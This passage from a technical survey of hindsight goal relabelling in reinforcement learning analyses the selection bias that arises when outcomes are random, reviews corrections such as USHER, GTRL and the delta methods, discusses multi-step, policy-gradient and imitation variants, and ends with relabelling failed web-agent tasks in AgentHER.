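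The program must store the last step, though. Suppose moving right from cell 2 succeeds 80% of the time. An agent with goal 3 ends its episode whenever that move succeeds, so a program that dropped the final transitions would keep only the failures, and moving right would appear never to work.

Missing coverage can also undo the benefit of a correct flag. In the example with goal 4, the target of 0.81 relied on a value of 0.9 for cell 2. The episode ended in cell 2, so the learner has to get that value from other episodes that continued past it. Without such episodes, the learner can only guess the value, even if the flag is correct.

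One solution is to keep recording after success. OGBench, a benchmark for learning from fixed datasets, does this in its maze data. The policy that collected the data ignored the task, so its runs continue past the goal. In OGBench's single-task datasets, each transition has a "masks" value, which is 0 when the task is complete, and a "terminals" value, which is 1 when the recording stops. Q-learning needs only "masks". One dataset has a million transitions in runs of 1,000 steps, so exactly 1,000 transitions have a "terminals" value of 1, while the number with a "masks" value of 0 depends on how often the agent reached the goal.

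The approach of Matthews and colleagues also extends coverage, because the agent starts towards its next goal from where it achieved the last one. An agent that has just made a pickaxe can use it to look for coal, whereas a full reset would send it back to the start without the pickaxe.

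## Does it matter that the new goal was chosen after seeing what happened?

The proof that relabelling gives a valid dataset holds for any rule for picking the new goal that doesn't depend on the next state s' or anything after it. HER's usual strategies break this condition because they pick a goal that the agent went on to achieve. If the result of an action is partly random, such a goal carries information about the random outcome. The resulting distortion is a *selection effect*, and it can make a dataset invalid even if every reward is correct and the goal has no effect on the environment.

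### A jump that always seems to work

Suppose an agent can jump, which lands it on one of four cells with equal probability. It then stays frozen there for the rest of the episode. Arriving at the goal cell earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the discount is 0.8. Jumping is worth 0.25, whichever cell is the goal. The agent can also walk to its goal, which always takes two steps and is worth 0.8, so it should walk.

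Now suppose the agent makes many jumps with randomly chosen commanded goals. The learner relabels 80% of them with the cell where the agent landed and leaves the other 20% alone. Among the records for cell 2, every relabelled jump landed on cell 2, because otherwise it would have a different label. Of the jumps that kept their commanded goal, only a quarter landed there. The estimated value of jumping is

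0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85.

Jumping now looks better than walking, so the agent jumps and misses its goal three times out of four.

Each record is valid on its own. The agent did jump and land on cell 2, and an agent pursuing cell 2 could have landed there too. But a jump to cell 3 enters the data as a success for cell 3 and hardly ever as a failure for cell 2. Collecting more jumps doesn't help, since the learner will label them the same way. With 1,000 cells instead of four, the true value would be 0.001 and the estimate would still be about 0.8.

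### The condition on choosing goals

In the earlier proof, c(g'|s,a,g) was the probability of picking the new goal g'. If the choice depends on the outcome, this becomes c(g'|s,a,s',g), and the share of the dataset with a particular s, a, s' and g' is

P(s'|s,a) · Σ_g d(s,g) π(a|s,g) c(g'|s,a,s',g).

The sum now contains s', so it can favour some outcomes over others. Blier and Ollivier trace HER's bias to this dependence. For the dataset to be valid, its distribution has to factor into

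μ(s,a,g') · P(s'|s,a),

where μ can be any distribution over states, actions and new goals. The learner may prefer nearby goals, difficult goals or goals that suit the action. But once s and a are fixed, its choice must reveal nothing more about s'.

When outcomes are random, HER's "final" and "future" strategies generally fail this test. Drawing goals from the whole episode partly fails, because only the goals achieved before the action pass. Drawing them from all of training nearly passes, since a single transition has little influence on such a large collection, but this strategy performed worst in Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot experiments.

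Blier and Ollivier point out that the learner could always use the goal achieved in s, before the action. This would remove the bias but bring back the problem of rare rewards that HER was meant to solve.

The condition also applies when the new label is a task instead of a place. The methods of Li and colleagues and of Eysenbach and colleagues label an episode with the task on which it turned out well. A reckless drive that happened to avoid a crash might get the label "drive fast", while an identical drive that crashed gets some other label. An agent trained on these records would underestimate the danger of driving fast. DHER pairs an agent's path with a moving goal's path because the two met, so it has the same weakness if either the agent or the goal moves at random. The goals in its tests did not move at random.

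### Why determinism makes the choice harmless

In a deterministic environment, the state s and action a determine s', so once s and a are known, the new goal adds no information about s'. The sum in the formula therefore no longer varies with the outcome, and the distribution factors as required. Blier and Ollivier use this to prove that HER is an unbiased form of Q-learning in deterministic environments. Many simulated robot tasks are deterministic, which helps explain HER's success on them.

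The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that its exploration policy has some chance of choosing any action. Under these assumptions, the learner gets data on every combination of state, action and goal, so Q-learning's usual guarantee applies in a finite environment.

Coverage and selection are separate problems. If a door opens only one way, the agent may never learn how to reach some goals from the far side, but the data it has is undistorted. Full coverage doesn't remove the distortion from selection, so the jumping agent could try every action in every cell forever and still value the jump at 0.85.

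Determinism is sufficient for a valid dataset, but it isn't necessary. Random outcomes do no harm if all of them are equally likely to lead to the new goal, and little harm if they are nearly so. In an example from *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), an action leads to A or B with equal probability, and the goal is one step from A and ten steps from B. If the agent reaches the goal either way, and the learner picks later goals with a probability that falls by 1% per step, A accounts for about 52% of the records for this goal instead of 50%. The jump does much more harm because an unlucky landing rules out the goal.

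### The freeze action

The jump is a small case of a general counterexample by Blier and Ollivier. They take any environment with a finite number of states and add an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. They prove that HER overestimates the value of this action for every goal and from every state where the agent isn't already frozen. The proof assumes that the agent tries every action and visits every state, so a lack of exploration can't explain the overestimate.

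Whether the agent chooses to freeze depends on the alternatives, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent always will. If the jumping agent could walk to its goal in one step, walking would be worth 1, and the agent would still choose to walk.

Blier and Ollivier tested the effect in a continuous space whose edges wrap around, so an agent that leaves one side re-enters on the opposite side. Each action moves the agent along one axis, with random noise. In the four-dimensional version with a freeze action, HER failed to learn, but Q-learning without relabelling succeeded.

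Without the freeze action, HER learned faster than the alternatives, even though the noise made the environment random. The noise was probably harmless because the agent could correct a small nudge on its next move. In six dimensions, HER still learned, but Q-learning without relabelling failed because it almost never found a reward.

### How large is the distortion?

Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, derive the size of the distortion for any transition. It follows from Bayes' rule, which relates the chance of an outcome given the label to the chance of the label given the outcome:

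P(s'|s,a,g') = P(s'|s,a) × P(g'|s,a,s') / P(g'|s,a).

The fraction at the end is the bias ratio. Its numerator is the chance that the learner picks g' after this outcome, and its denominator is the average of that chance over all outcomes of the action. A ratio above 1 means that the outcome appears too often under g'. (Both chances also depend on the commanded goal, which affects where the agent goes next, and on how many steps are left in the episode.)

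For a jump that lands on cell 2, the chance that its record has cell 2 as the goal is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. For a jump that lands elsewhere, the chance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The average over all jumps is 0.25. Dividing each chance by this average gives ratios of 3.4 for success and 0.2 for failure. Multiplying 3.4 by the true probability of 0.25 gives 0.85, as before.

### Two earlier corrections

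Plappert and colleagues called for an unbiased version of HER in 2018. Lanka and Wu (2018) proposed a correction in *ARCHER*, but they attributed the bias to the action. They argue that an agent pursuing the new goal would probably have acted differently, so the relabelled record exaggerates how likely the action was. They correct for this by making rewards larger on relabelled records than on original ones, which pushes the policy towards the recorded actions.

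This doesn't address the selection effect. Q-learning can already use unlikely actions. The problem is the overrepresented outcome, and larger rewards for relabelled successes make it worse. Doubling those rewards would raise the estimate for the jump from 0.85 to 1.65, although it would inflate the value of walking too. The same transition and goal would also earn different rewards depending on where the label came from, which breaks the earlier requirement that the reward be a fixed function.

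ARCHER learned from less experience than HER on two simulated tasks, reaching with an arm and flicking a spinner. But the randomness in those tasks came from the starting positions and targets, so the results provide little evidence about lucky outcomes.

A later method, Bias-Corrected HER (BHER), calculates weights for relabelled records. Schramm and colleagues argue that its derivation is wrong because it assumes P(s'|s,a,g) = P(s'|s,a) for relabelled goals. This equation holds for a commanded goal, since the agent receives it before acting and the environment ignores it, but not for a goal taken from what happened next. For example, a jump lands on cell 2 with probability 0.25, but a jump that the learner relabelled with cell 2 certainly landed there.

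The mistake is an easy one to make, because the environment ignores both kinds of goal. Whether a goal *affects* the outcome and whether it *reveals* the outcome are different questions. (Goals that do affect the outcome, such as the attendant's visitors in an earlier section, are a separate problem.)

### Weighting lucky outcomes down

The natural correction is to divide each record's weight by its bias ratio. But if the learner relabels every jump with its landing cell, the records for cell 2 contain no failures to weight. Schramm and colleagues therefore mix in goals drawn independently of the outcome. If a share α of the records have independent goals, the weight for each record is

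W = f(g'|s,a) / [ α f(g'|s,a) + (1 − α) f(g'|s') ],

where f is the chance that hindsight picks g', first without knowing the outcome and then knowing it.

In the four-cell example, the randomly commanded goals that the learner kept can serve as the independent goals, so α is 0.2. The probability that hindsight relabelling chooses cell 2 is 0.25 before the outcome is known, 1 if the outcome is cell 2, and 0 if it is any other cell.

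| Outcome of the jump | Share of records for cell 2 | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lands on cell 2 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Lands elsewhere | 0.15 | 5 | 0.75 |

The weighted records give the true value of 0.25.

The formula is exact only if α is the share of independent goals among the records for that particular s, a and g'. Suppose the independent goals came from 100 cells, and the jump could reach only four of them. Independent draws would then make up only about 1% of the jumps recorded for a reachable cell, and failures would need a weight of about 100 instead of 5. Schramm and colleagues use one α for all goals, so their correction would be incomplete in a case like this.

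USHER learns f with a neural network alongside the action values, which takes about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER. Large weights make learning unstable, so USHER limits them to between 1/(1 + c) and 1 + c. Schramm and colleagues found that a c of about 0.3 worked best.

This limit can leave much of the bias in place. In the four-cell example, it would change the weights from 0.29 and 5 to 0.77 and 1.3, giving an estimate of 0.77. The agent would barely prefer walking, and the estimate would still be three times too high.

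In the experiments, USHER avoided several gambles that HER took:

- In a grid with a short route through a square that had a 75% chance of stopping the robot, HER took the short route. USHER took a longer, safe one.
- A simulated car trained with HER ran red lights, while one trained with USHER waited.
- A simulated robot had to throw a ball at a target, with a 50% chance of wind. Its success rate was 75% with USHER and 55% with HER.
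- A wheeled robot had a fast route that was sometimes blocked. In simulation, its success rate was close to 100% with USHER and about 50% with HER. On the physical robot with the route blocked, the scores were 6 out of 10 and 4 out of 10, which is too few trials to show a reliable difference.

In a second car task, HER performed well when the car's actions had little noise, but its overestimates grew as the noise increased. On three standard arm tasks where HER is unbiased (reaching, pushing and sliding), USHER matched it, so the weights did not noticeably hurt performance.

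The throwing task also breaks one of USHER's assumptions. The wind stays the same for a whole episode but isn't part of the state, so the state and action don't contain everything that affects the outcome. USHER underestimated its chances of success on this task, though it still did better than HER.

### When the reward goal and the policy goal coincide

USHER's derivation separates the *policy goal* g_π, which the agent pursues, from the *reward goal* g_r, which determines its reward. The two are normally the same. The learner estimates Q(s,a,g_r,g_π), the return for g_r if the agent continues to pursue g_π. Relabelling changes only the reward goal. To choose an action, the agent needs only the values where the two goals are the same.

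Schramm and colleagues prove that HER's bias can vanish at exactly those values, without any weights. Suppose goals are points in a continuous space. An agent has zero probability of landing exactly on the point it was aiming for, so a relabelled record almost never has two identical goals. The records that do have kept their commanded goal, which nobody chose by looking at the outcome.

In practice, this result gives much less protection than it seems to. Only the records that the learner didn't relabel count towards the unbiased values. Relabelled records can help only because the network tends to give similar values to similar goals, and the bias can spread in the same way. Schramm and colleagues warn that removing the bias could take an unacceptable amount of data. The correct values may also jump where the two goals meet, which is hard for a network to represent.

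The proof also fails if there are only a few goals. When the jumping agent aims for cell 2 and lands there, relabelling produces a record with cell 2 as both the commanded goal and the relabelled goal. Out of 100 jumps with cell 2 as the commanded goal, 20 keep their label, and 5 of those succeed. The learner relabels the other 80, of which 20 landed on cell 2. The records where both goals are cell 2 then contain 25 successes out of 40, which gives an estimate of 0.625, so separating the goals reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

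### Choosing goals without looking

The learner can avoid the selection effect by drawing new goals independently of the outcome. In the four-cell example, a quarter of the resulting records are successes, which gives the right value directly. Updating every goal, as Matthews and colleagues do, also avoids the effect, because each jump counts as one success and three failures. But when there are many goals, independent draws rarely produce a success, so the learner gets little signal.

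Blier and Ollivier's *delta methods* try to keep the signal without the bias. After each transition, their version of Q-learning makes two separate changes:

1. It raises the value for the goal that the agent achieved by a fixed amount.
2. It draws another goal independently and moves its value towards the discounted value of the next state, with no reward added.

With the first change, the learner learns about some goal from every transition. The second keeps the values from growing without limit by lowering them wherever the future doesn't justify them. At the correct values, the two changes cancel out on average.

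For the jump with rewards for arrival, let q be the current value for cell 2. A quarter of jumps land on cell 2, and each raises q by a small amount η. The independent draw also picks cell 2 a quarter of the time, and each such draw lowers q by ηq because a frozen agent has no further reward to come. These changes balance when q is 1. The method measures values relative to how often each goal is drawn, so dividing q by the number of goals, four, gives the correct value of 0.25.

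The delta methods are unbiased even if outcomes are random, but they scale badly. They learned to move a robot arm to a target, but unlike HER, they learned nothing on FetchPush, where the arm has to push a cube. The arm often pushed the cube by accident, so poor exploration wasn't the reason they failed.

Blier and Ollivier suggest two causes. First, the network has to represent very high values close to a goal and very low ones elsewhere. Second, the first change only lets the learner learn about the goal it is already at. It learns the value of earlier states for that goal only when an independent draw picks that goal. HER speeds this up by choosing goals related to the agent's path, but this choice also introduces the bias.

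The table combines the results of Blier and Ollivier with those of Schramm and colleagues.

| Task | HER | Delta methods | USHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-dimensional space with a freeze action | Failed | Learned in one paper, struggled in the other | Learned |
| Moving an arm to a target | Learned | Learned | Matched HER |
| Pushing a cube | Learned | Failed | Matched HER |

Blier and Ollivier found that the delta methods could solve the first task, while Schramm and colleagues found that high variance limited the methods' performance on it. The setups differed in episode length, which was 200 steps in the first paper and 50 in the second.

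### Corrections from 2026

Researchers have recently looked for the same problem in agents that learn from a fixed dataset and can't test a lucky route themselves. A common test is OGBench's teleport maze, where a teleporter sends the agent at random to one of three exits, one of which is a dead end.

The effect may explain an uneven result in *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Its method beat HIQL, an existing method, by 60% to 32% and by 16% to 2% in two ordinary mazes, but lost by 21% to 27% in the teleport maze. The paper suggests that relabelling with future states taught the agent to count on exits it couldn't choose. The evidence is weak because HIQL's scores in the teleport maze varied widely between runs.

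Chowdhury and colleagues' method, GTRL, calculates a correction from the values that the learner already has, without USHER's extra network. It draws later goals with a probability that falls with delay at the same rate as the discount. The chance of picking g' after s' is then proportional to the value V(s',g'), and the inverse of the bias ratio becomes

Q(s,a,g') / [γ V(s',g')].

The numerator reflects the action's average outcome and the denominator the outcome that occurred, so the weight is below 1 if s' was a lucky result.

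This takes little computation, but the weight depends on the same estimates that it is supposed to correct. Strictly, computing the weight also requires the values of the policy that gathered the data, whereas GTRL is designed to learn a better policy.

Outcomes that make the goal unreachable, such as the dead end in the teleport maze, are also a problem because hindsight never pairs them with that goal. GTRL draws half of its goals from the whole dataset, which supplies some of the missing failures, but unlike USHER, it doesn't give them extra weight. For the four-cell jump with half of the goals drawn independently, the extra weight would lower the estimate only from 0.625 to 0.5.

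GTRL nevertheless had the best average success rate on four teleport tasks, at 42%, compared with 32.5% for Transitive RL, the method it builds on. Most of this gain may not come from the weight. When Chowdhury and colleagues stopped drawing goals from the whole dataset, success fell by up to 20 points on random tasks and by up to 61 points on deterministic ones. The deterministic tasks have no selection effect, so drawing goals from the whole dataset must also help in other ways, such as by covering pairs of states that no single episode connects. Removing only the weight also reduced success on the random tasks.

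*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) changes how the agent plans instead of reweighting its data. A "path mirage" is a route that looks reliable because a few lucky episodes followed it to the goal. The method trains a model to predict the next five steps from each state, and marks the states where the prediction is most uncertain as landmarks on a map. Before sending the agent to a landmark, the planner considers everywhere that recorded episodes went from there, including places from which the goal can't be reached.

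This brings back the failures that hindsight leaves out, and Bae and colleagues report especially large gains on long tasks with random outcomes. But the planner doesn't estimate the true odds. It gives a route infinite cost if a single branch leads to a dead end, even if the agent would take that branch only once in a thousand attempts. The agent also learns to travel between landmarks from goals it reached later in the same short stretch of an episode, so luck within each stretch can still mislead it.

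## Which learning methods can use a valid transition as it stands?

A valid relabelled transition can still be misleading for some learning methods. Validity covers only the reward and the next state, but some methods also assume that an agent pursuing the new goal g' would have been in state s, chosen action a, or acted the same way afterwards.

For example, suppose a building's lobby leads to a hall. One door in the hall opens into the library and another into a café, which also has a door to the library. An agent whose commanded goal is the café walks from the lobby to the hall to the café, and then a random exploratory move takes it into the library. The learner relabels all three steps with the library as the goal. Every move in this building succeeds, so there is no selection effect, and all three records are valid. The reward is 0 in the library and −1 elsewhere, the discount is 0.9,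 and the agent can stay in the library once it gets there.

### One-step Q-learning

One-step Q-learning can use these records as they stand, because its target assumes the best next move instead of the recorded one. For the step from the lobby to the hall, the best next move leads straight into the library and is worth 0, so the target is correctly −1. Rauber and colleagues also note, when comparing their method with HER, that HER needs no correction for the difference between the two policies.

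DDPG, used for many of the robot results in earlier sections, also trains a policy network π, but it can use the same records. Its target contains Q(s', π(s',g'), g'), the value of the action the current policy would take for the new goal. It improves the policy by shifting π(s,g') towards actions with higher values rather than towards the recorded action.

### Multi-step returns

One-step learning can be slow, because each update passes news of a reward back by only one transition. A multi-step method adds up the rewards from n recorded steps before it falls back on an estimate:

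r(s₁,g') + γ r(s₂,g') + … + γⁿ⁻¹ r(sₙ,g') + γⁿ max_b Q(sₙ,b,g')

Here s₁ to sₙ are the states that followed the first action. A single arrival at the goal now affects the targets of n transitions. But the rewards after the first depend on later actions, which the agent chose for the commanded goal.

The table gives the targets for the step from the lobby to the hall, assuming the learner's estimates for later states are already correct.

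| Recorded steps used | Calculation | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 + 0.9 × 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 0 | −1.9 |
| 3 | −1 − 0.9 + 0 + 0.729 × 0 | −1.9 |

The longer targets lower the value of going to the hall because they include the detour through the café. At −1.9, going to the hall looks no better than a three-step route to the library, although the agent could get there in two. More records of the same detour would not correct this.

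Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, derive the size of the error for policies that always choose the same action in the same situation. The true value minus the n-step target is, on average,

Σᵢ γⁱ [ Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ,g'), g') − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ, g') ], for i from 1 to n − 1.

Each term compares the action the policy would take for the new goal with the recorded action. In the building example, only the choice in the hall contributes, adding 0.9 × [0 − (−1)] = 0.9. When n = 1, the sum has no terms, so one-step learning doesn't have this error.

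Any method that reuses old experience in multi-step targets faces this problem, but it is usually milder without relabelling, because the old actions came from an earlier version of the same policy rather than from a policy with a different aim. When Yang and colleagues extended HER to n steps, performance fell as n grew, both when a simulated arm picked up a box and when a simulated hand moved its fingertips to target positions. The fall was steeper for the hand. That fits a bound they prove on the average error, which grows with n and with the share of steps that miss the goal.

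A standard correction weights the later rewards by how likely the new policy is to choose the recorded actions. If the policy is deterministic, that weight is 1 when the recorded action matches the policy's choice and 0 otherwise. With continuous actions, an exact match almost never happens, so the correction discards the later steps and leaves only one-step learning.

Yang and colleagues therefore tried two other repairs:

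- MHER(λ) averages the targets for 1 to n steps and gives the longer ones less weight. With their usual λ of 0.7 and three steps, the target in the building would be −1.49, which reduces the error without removing it.
- MMHER learns a model of the dynamics. It keeps the first recorded step and uses the model to imagine what the current policy would do next for the new goal. If the model and the policy were both accurate, the imagined agent would go straight from the hall to the library, and the target would be −1. Because models make mistakes, the method mixes this target with the one-step target.

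Both methods learned faster than HER across eight simulated robot tasks. Averaging worked better on most of the arm tasks, and the model worked better on the hand tasks, where the original error was larger. These tests used only two or three steps.

(The name MHER is ambiguous. Here it stands for Multi-step HER, but Yang, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *MHER*, use it for Model-based HER. Their method uses a dynamics model to choose the new *goal*, from places the agent might have gone next, and computes one-step targets from the real transition.)

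#### Longer targets

Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to use up to ten steps. They separate errors that build up on the way to the goal from those that build up once the agent is there.

The corridor from earlier sections shows how bad the second kind can be. Suppose every move works, and an agent with goal 0 explores by stepping right from cell 1 to cell 2, then walks left to cell 0. The learner relabels the first step with goal 2. That step reached the goal, so its true value is 0. But its three-step target is 0 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × (−1) = −2.44, because the agent then walked away. This is lower than −1.9, the true value of stepping left from cell 1, so the target makes stepping onto the goal look worse than stepping away from it.

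To fix this, Wu and Chen stop adding recorded rewards at the first state that satisfies the goal and use the learner's estimate from there. In this example, that restores the correct target of 0.

They argue that the recorded actions in the steps before the goal are sometimes worth learning from. Early in training, an agent may not know about the direct door to the library, and the detour through the café is better than wandering around the hall. Their method therefore gives three times as much weight to targets above the current estimate as to targets below it. If half of the records went straight from the hall to the library and half went through the café, an ordinary average of the two-step targets would be −1.45, while this weighting would give about −1.23. They tested the method only in deterministic environments. Where outcomes are random, favouring high targets would also favour lucky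 outcomes.

With seven steps on six robot tasks and ten on two grid tasks, the combined method had a higher success rate than HER on four tasks and matched it on the other four. It had trouble with the puck-sliding task because, once the puck is moving, the arm's actions no longer matter. The targets then differ mainly through estimation errors, and the method favours those that are too high. On the larger grid, its success rate ranged from about 30% to over 95% across runs. Stopping at the goal looks like the safer of the two repairs, because adding it alone to MHER(λ) improved the results on every task, including puck sliding.

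### Policy gradients

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They make an action more likely if high rewards followed it, on average, when the agent acted under that policy. An agent learning to reach the library needs an average over trips it makes while heading for the library, but relabelled trips occur as often as they would if it were heading for the café.

The formula for the probability of an episode, given earlier, provides a correction. Dividing the probability of an episode τ under the new goal by its probability under the commanded goal cancels every factor that describes the environment:

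p(τ|g') / p(τ|g) = Πᵢ π(aᵢ|sᵢ,g') / π(aᵢ|sᵢ,g)

This again requires that the dynamics don't depend on the goal, and also that the starting state doesn't. If a robot starts near the door whenever its goal is in the garden, that causes no trouble for Q-learning, but here it would leave an extra factor in the ratio.

Rauber and colleagues use these ratios in the *hindsight policy gradient*. (Their paper uses g and g' the other way round.) Without discounting, the direction in which to change the policy is the average, over episodes gathered for g, of

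Σ_g' p(g') Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ,g') Σₖ Wₖ r(sₖ₊₁,g'), where k runs from t to the end of the episode and

Wₖ = Πᵢ π(aᵢ|sᵢ,g') / π(aᵢ|sᵢ,g), for i from 1 to k.

The factor p(g') is how often the environment sets the goal g'. The term ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ,g') is the change that makes action aₜ more likely under the new goal. Each later reward gets a weight Wₖ that covers every action up to that reward, including those before step t, because those earlier actions determine how often the agent would have reached sₜ.

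Suppose the agent takes the café door with probability 0.9 when it is heading for the café and 0.1 when it is heading for the library, and acts the same way in the lobby with either goal. After the turn into the café, the weight is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, so the detour counts for much less than its frequency in the data would suggest.

Rauber and colleagues use a reward of 0 everywhere except at the goal. A goal the agent never reached then adds zero to the sum, so the learner can skip it without causing a selection effect. This shortcut would not work with HER's usual reward of −1 for every miss.

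Learning with the exact estimator was unstable in early trials, so Rauber and colleagues divided each weight by the sum of the corresponding weights in the batch. This adds some bias but reduces the noise. On the 16-bit flipping task, the resulting method learned well, while ordinary policy gradients did no better than chance. Versions without the ratios were more sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. The method did far better than DQN plus HER at pushing a block, but clearly worse in a four-room grid and in Ms. Pac-Man. Episodes in these tests had at most about 50 steps, so the products had fairly few factors.

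#### What happens in long episodes

The product of 100 ratios of 0.94 is only 0.002, even though each ratio is close to 1. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* reports what happens to these products in practice. Its method relabels failed attempts by a robot that follows written instructions, and trains with GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares a group of attempts and reinforces the better ones.

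| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Median ratio for a single step | 0.94 |
| Median product of ratios | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² |
| Products so small that the computer rounded them to zero | 16.6% |
| Share of the total weight carried by the largest 10% of products | 68.7% |

With the exact correction, training thus uses only a few of the episodes. Both this version and one with rescaled weights, similar to the repair by Rauber and colleagues, did worse than GRPO without relabelling.

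The researchers kept only the ratio for the current step, π(aₜ|oₜ,g') / π_old(aₜ|oₜ,g), where oₜ is what the robot observes and π_old is the policy that gathered the data. This ratio accounts for how likely the action was under each instruction, but it does not account for how the new instruction would have changed the earlier actions and therefore the situations the robot met. GRPO also credits each action with the result of the whole attempt, which depended on later actions chosen for the old instruction.

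The resulting estimate is biased but much less noisy, and training with it remained stable. The researchers argue that the bias is small when the two instructions lead to similar actions, citing the median of 0.94. The median is weak evidence, because the tiny products from the same data suggest that a robot following the new instruction would rarely have produced most of these episodes, even though its individual actions would often have been similar. The better argument for the single-step ratio is that it worked where the exact correction failed.

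*Off-Context GRPO* (2026) applies this kind of correction in the opposite direction: it changes a language model's prompt before the attempt, then reweights the update to match the original prompt. Another option is to keep relabelled data out of the policy gradient. In the PPO version of Dual LEO, Matthews and colleagues train the agent only on the goals it was pursuing, while a separate Q-network learns about every goal. An extra training term pulls the agent towards the actions with the highest Q-values, so the method needs no ratios between goals.

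### Imitation

The simplest way to use relabelled experience is to copy it, by training the policy to predict each recorded action as the right one for the new goal, without rewards or values. Unlike the other methods, this assumes that the action was a good way to reach g'.

The trip through the café shows why this can fail. The agent did take the café door from the hall and later reach the library, but taking that door is a poor way to get from the hall to the library.

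*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, a 2019 paper that popularised this approach, avoids the problem by defining success only as being at the goal at the last step. The detour is then as good as any other way of being in the library after three steps. The assumption becomes false again if the agent is also meant to arrive quickly.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) show in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that copying can make a good policy worse. Suppose an agent already takes the direct door whenever its goal is the library. Out of 100 trips through the hall, 90 are for the café and 10 are for the library, and half of the café trips end in the library. Relabelling each trip with the place where it ended gives 55 trips the library label, and 45 of those turned into the café. The copied policy therefore takes the detour 82% of the time when its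 goal is the library.

In general, if β(a|s) is the agent's average behaviour across all its commanded goals, imitation produces a policy proportional to

β(a|s) · Q(s,a,g'),

where Q is the chance of reaching g' later under that average behaviour, with earlier arrivals counting for more. The factor Q favours useful actions. The trouble comes from β, which mixes in habits that the agent developed for other goals. The mixing does little harm if different goals take the agent to different places or call for similar actions. Otherwise, repeated rounds of relabelling and copying can make the policy steadily worse, and neither more data nor a larger network prevents this.

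Eysenbach and colleagues propose dividing the copied policy's probabilities by those of the average behaviour. In the example, the copied policy takes the café door 82% of the time and the direct door 18%, while the average behaviour is 90% and 10%. The resulting ratios are 0.91 and 1.82, which correctly make the direct door twice as likely as the café door to lead to the library. The method then multiplies the agent's existing policy for the library by these ratios.

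Their proof that this reaches a nearly optimal policy also requires discarding any episode whose probability under the new goal differs too much from its probability under the old one. They left this step out of their main experiments because they found it unnecessary in practice, so the proof doesn't cover the version they tested.

On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, the repair produced a median improvement of only 3%. Skewing the agent's actions raised the median improvement to 149%, and skewing the goals raised it to 62%. The good results of plain imitation on the standard tasks may therefore depend on unusually even data.

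In a test on simulated robots, *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* reports a success rate of 1.5% for imitation, against 22.8% for GRPO without relabelling. The researchers had adapted the imitation method from another setting, which may explain some of the gap.

*Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (Zhang and Stadie, 2022) compares copying with Q-learning more directly. It also tests adding imitation to HER, first for all relabelled actions and then only for those that, according to the learned values, brought the agent closer to the goal. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

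| Task | Imitation | HER | HER plus imitation of everything | HER plus selective imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a place in four rooms | 78% | 86% | 83% | 96% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 50% | 51% | 35% | 58% |
| Pushing a puck | 45% | 55% | 53% | 66% |
| Opening a door | 19% | 84% | 76% | 89% |
| Turning a valve | 17% | 20% | 17% | 28% |

Copying everything lowered HER's average on all five tasks, although some of the drops are no larger than the variation between runs. Selective copying raised the average on all five tasks.

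However, the selection rule does not reliably detect detours. It compares the value of the recorded action with that of the best action in the next state. When the goal is the library, turning into the café has a value of −1 and the best move from the café has a value of 0, so the rule counts the turn as progress and the learner would still copy it.

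## Do the conditions hold when goals are written instructions?

Robots and software agents now often receive their goals as sentences, such as "put the green container in the bowl" or "list my open issues". When a goal is a position, a short formula can extract the achieved goal from the state and compute the reward. No such formula exists for most sentences, so a language model usually writes a request that the failed attempt would have satisfied and judges whether the attempt satisfied it.

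The earlier proof still applies if the state includes everything the agent has seen and written so far. Each piece of text the agent writes is then an action, and a website's reply is the environment's response. A web shop returns the same results for the same search, whatever the agent's instructions were, so the condition on the dynamics often holds. It fails when the agent chats with a customer who knows what they asked for, because the customer's replies depend on the goal, like the attendant's. The other conditions are harder to meet.

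### Turning failed web tasks into successes

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, relabels the failures of agents that browse websites and call online tools. Ding calls a request a valid hindsight goal for a recorded attempt if

- the agent's observations support every factual claim that the request implies, and
- two language models each judge, with a confidence above some threshold, that the attempt is a successful demonstration of the request.

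This definition of a valid transition differs from the one used so far because it depends partly on the judges' opinions and does not specify how often an outcome should occur.

The pipeline has four stages:

1. A detector classifies the failure. It discards attempts that contain nothing useful or have severe errors, such as invented observations.
2. An extractor lists what the agent achieved.
3. One model writes a new request and rates its own confidence. A second, independently trained model checks the request against the full record. The first model gets up to three tries.
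4. A program stores the accepted request with the original attempt as a training example.

If no request passes both judges, the pipeline can fall back on one that only its writer approved, even if the writer's confidence was 20% below the usual threshold.

Three human annotators checked samples of the accepted labels and rejected 5.9% (about 10 of 169) when the pipeline used one judge and 2.9% (about 4 of 137) when it used two. The size of the improvement is uncertain because so few labels were rejected.

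The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now dated model, on 200 tasks from WebArena, a set of test websites. None of these tasks appeared in training. The scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do, but the differences between rows are informative.

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 8.2% |
| 3,000 failures with their original requests | 13.9% |
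| Successes only | 17.8% |
| Failures with random new requests | 20.4% |
| Relabelled failures, no confidence filter | 22.3% |
| Relabelled failures, one judge | 25.7% |
| Relabelled failures, two judges | 26.5% |

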